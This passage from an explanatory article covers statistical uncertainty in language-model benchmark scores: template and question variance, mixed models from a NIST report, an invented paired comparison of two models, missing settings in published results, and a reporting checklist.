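With one template, the standard error cannot fall below 1.2 points, however many questions are asked. Gu and colleagues use a similar argument to justify sampling 1,000 questions, saying that prompt formatting generally matters more than the extra precision. On these numbers, they are partly right. Asking 10,000 questions with one template would cut the error by 30 percent, but spreading the same 10,000 replies over five templates and 2,000 questions would cut it by 44 percent.

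An evaluator who claims only that a model got a certain score with a certain template can drop the first term. A similar choice arises for the questions, and it is the main subject of a second NIST publication, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in an exam, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The usual standard error treats the questions as a sample, so it is right for generalised accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on GPQA Diamond without differing significantly on graduate science questions in general.

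Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. A simple version uses PromptEval's equation, with the ability of each language model in place of the quality of each template. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each language model, which is what the evaluator wants to know, but treats question difficulties as random draws from one bell curve, whose width it also estimates. The answers of all the models together then provide information about the questions. They applied this method to 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and a multilingual version of MMLU, and got nearly the same accuracies as from plain averages, with narrower intervals.

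The narrower intervals depend on assumptions that an evaluator has to check, such as the bell curve for the questions. But the method also separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. NIST's own summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on the task about small tables than on the task about whether an argument is valid, but their results varied more from one question to the next. By the formula above, extra questions would help more on the table task and extra runs more on the argument task.

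The same equation can include the template as a third term, drawn from its own bell curve. With data on several templates, the evaluator could then estimate all three variances instead of guessing them.

### An invented comparison of two models

Models J and K answer the same 1,000 questions with five templates, first without examples and then with five examples. The examples, their order, and the tested rule for extracting answers from replies are the same throughout. The numbers are invented, and accuracies are in percent.

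| Template | J, no examples | K, no examples | J − K | J, five examples | K, five examples | J − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 2.9 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 3.3 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 74.9 | 74.6 | 0.3 | 76.8 | 77.3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 78.5 | 74.6 | 3.9 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 77.0 | 74.6 | 2.4 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 0.5 |

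Because both models used every template, the evaluator can work with the differences and ignore how good each template is in general. The calculation has two parts:

1. The differences without examples have a standard deviation of 1.45 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.65. With only five values, the 95% margin is 2.78 standard errors and not 1.96, so it is 1.8 points. The same steps give 0.8 points with five examples.
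2. For the questions, the evaluator averages J's advantage over the five templates on each question, which gives 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose that their standard deviation is 0.36 in both conditions. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 1.14 points.

For a claim about these 1,000 questions, only the first error counts. For a claim about questions of this kind in general, the two errors combine. Without examples, the combined error is √(0.65² + 1.14²) = 1.31, which gives a margin of 2.6 points. This margin is slightly too wide because both errors include the interaction term.

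| J's lead over K | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| On these 1,000 questions, with templates like these | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 0.5 ± 0.8 |
| On questions like these in general | 2.4 ± 2.6 | 0.5 ± 2.3 |

J does better than K on this exam when neither gets examples. Five examples remove most of J's lead, because K gains 2.3 points from them and J gains 0.4. We can't conclude from these results that J is better at such questions in general, with or without examples. If the variances stayed the same, about 1,200 questions would be enough to show that J is better without examples.

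Using a single template would have made the answer look more certain than it is. Suppose that under template 1, without examples, J alone was right on 95 questions and K alone on 66. The paired interval for J's lead would then be 2.9 ± 2.5 points, which excludes zero, and the evaluator would have concluded that J is the better model in general. But that interval applies only to template 1, and under template 4 the lead is 0.3 points.

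An evaluator could also report very different results from the same table. If both models get the same prompt, J could lead by 3.9 points (template 5, no examples) or K by 0.5 (template 4, five examples). With the best prompt for each model, J scores 78.5% and K scores 77.5%, a lead of 1.0 points, though an evaluator who picked those prompts by their test scores would have overstated both results. If J's developer compared J's best score with K's lowest, J would lead by 4.6 points. Each of these leads is calculated correctly from the table, but a reader who saw only one could not tell which prompts had been compared or how they were chosen.

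### What published results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked how often published results include the settings needed to rerun the test. Their system gathers results from leaderboards, testing programs and community contributions into one database, which then covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It looks for these settings for each combination of model, benchmark and measure.

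Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For ordinary exams, the only basic settings are the temperature and the limit on reply length. The limit was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. The basic settings don't include the number of examples or the wording of the prompt, so a result could report every basic setting and still be impossible to repeat.

Developers' scores were missing the most details. Among 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties' results had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' had none. Some of this difference may come from how the database collects results, since a setting that a developer gives only in a long document may never reach it. For example, Anthropic's June system card states a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply for its multilingual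 MMLU score. Readers who rely on leaderboards would miss such a setting too.

Only 1.8% of the pairs had scores from more than one party, so usually nobody has checked a score independently. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of those groups (51.9%) the scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower rate, 7.2%, across all the pairs with more than one reporting party.

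The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark, regardless of how much scores vary by chance. On a mathematics exam with 30 questions, two answers are worth 6.7 points, so two runs of the same model can easily differ by more than that threshold. On an exam with 1,000 questions, a gap of 5 points between two organisations almost certainly means that they tested the model differently. The 51.9% therefore mixes noise with real differences in set-up, which are hard to separate without the missing settings.

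The Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but it was blank for every benchmark.

### A checklist

The International Network does not say which items evaluators with little time or money should prioritize. For multiple-choice exams, the scoring path is a good place to start, because a broken one lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 56 points. Most of the other entries only require saving a file. The last column gives a sample entry for the invented comparison of J and K.

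| What to report | What the entry should contain | Entry for J and K |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full text sent to each model for at least one question per template, with the chat template and any hidden instructions | Five templates, each with one complete prompt for J and one for K |
| Examples and their order | Where the examples came from, who or what chose them, and the order in the prompt | The exam's five development questions in source order, the same for both models |
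| Number of examples | The number for each model and exam, including "none" | None and five, reported separately |
| Scoring path | Letter probabilities, option texts or written replies; the extraction rule; the treatment and share of unreadable replies and refusals | Written replies; the last letter in the required format; unreadable replies count as wrong (J 0.4%, K 0.9%) |
| Runs and settings | Runs per question and how they combine into one mark; model version, provider, temperature, token limit, reasoning setting and safeguards | One run per question and template; temperature 0; 4,096 tokens; reasoning off for both models |
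| Spread | The number of templates, the mean, the highest and lowest scores, and the paired difference with its margin | Without examples, spreads of 3.6 points for J and 1.2 for K; with five, 1.1 and 1.5 |
| Tuning effort for each model | How many prompts and settings the team tried, on which questions, and whether each model got the same budget | No tuning; the team fixed all five templates before the first run |
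| Source of rivals' scores | Who ran the rival model and when; for a copied score, its protocol and every difference from the evaluator's own | The same team ran both models in the same week |
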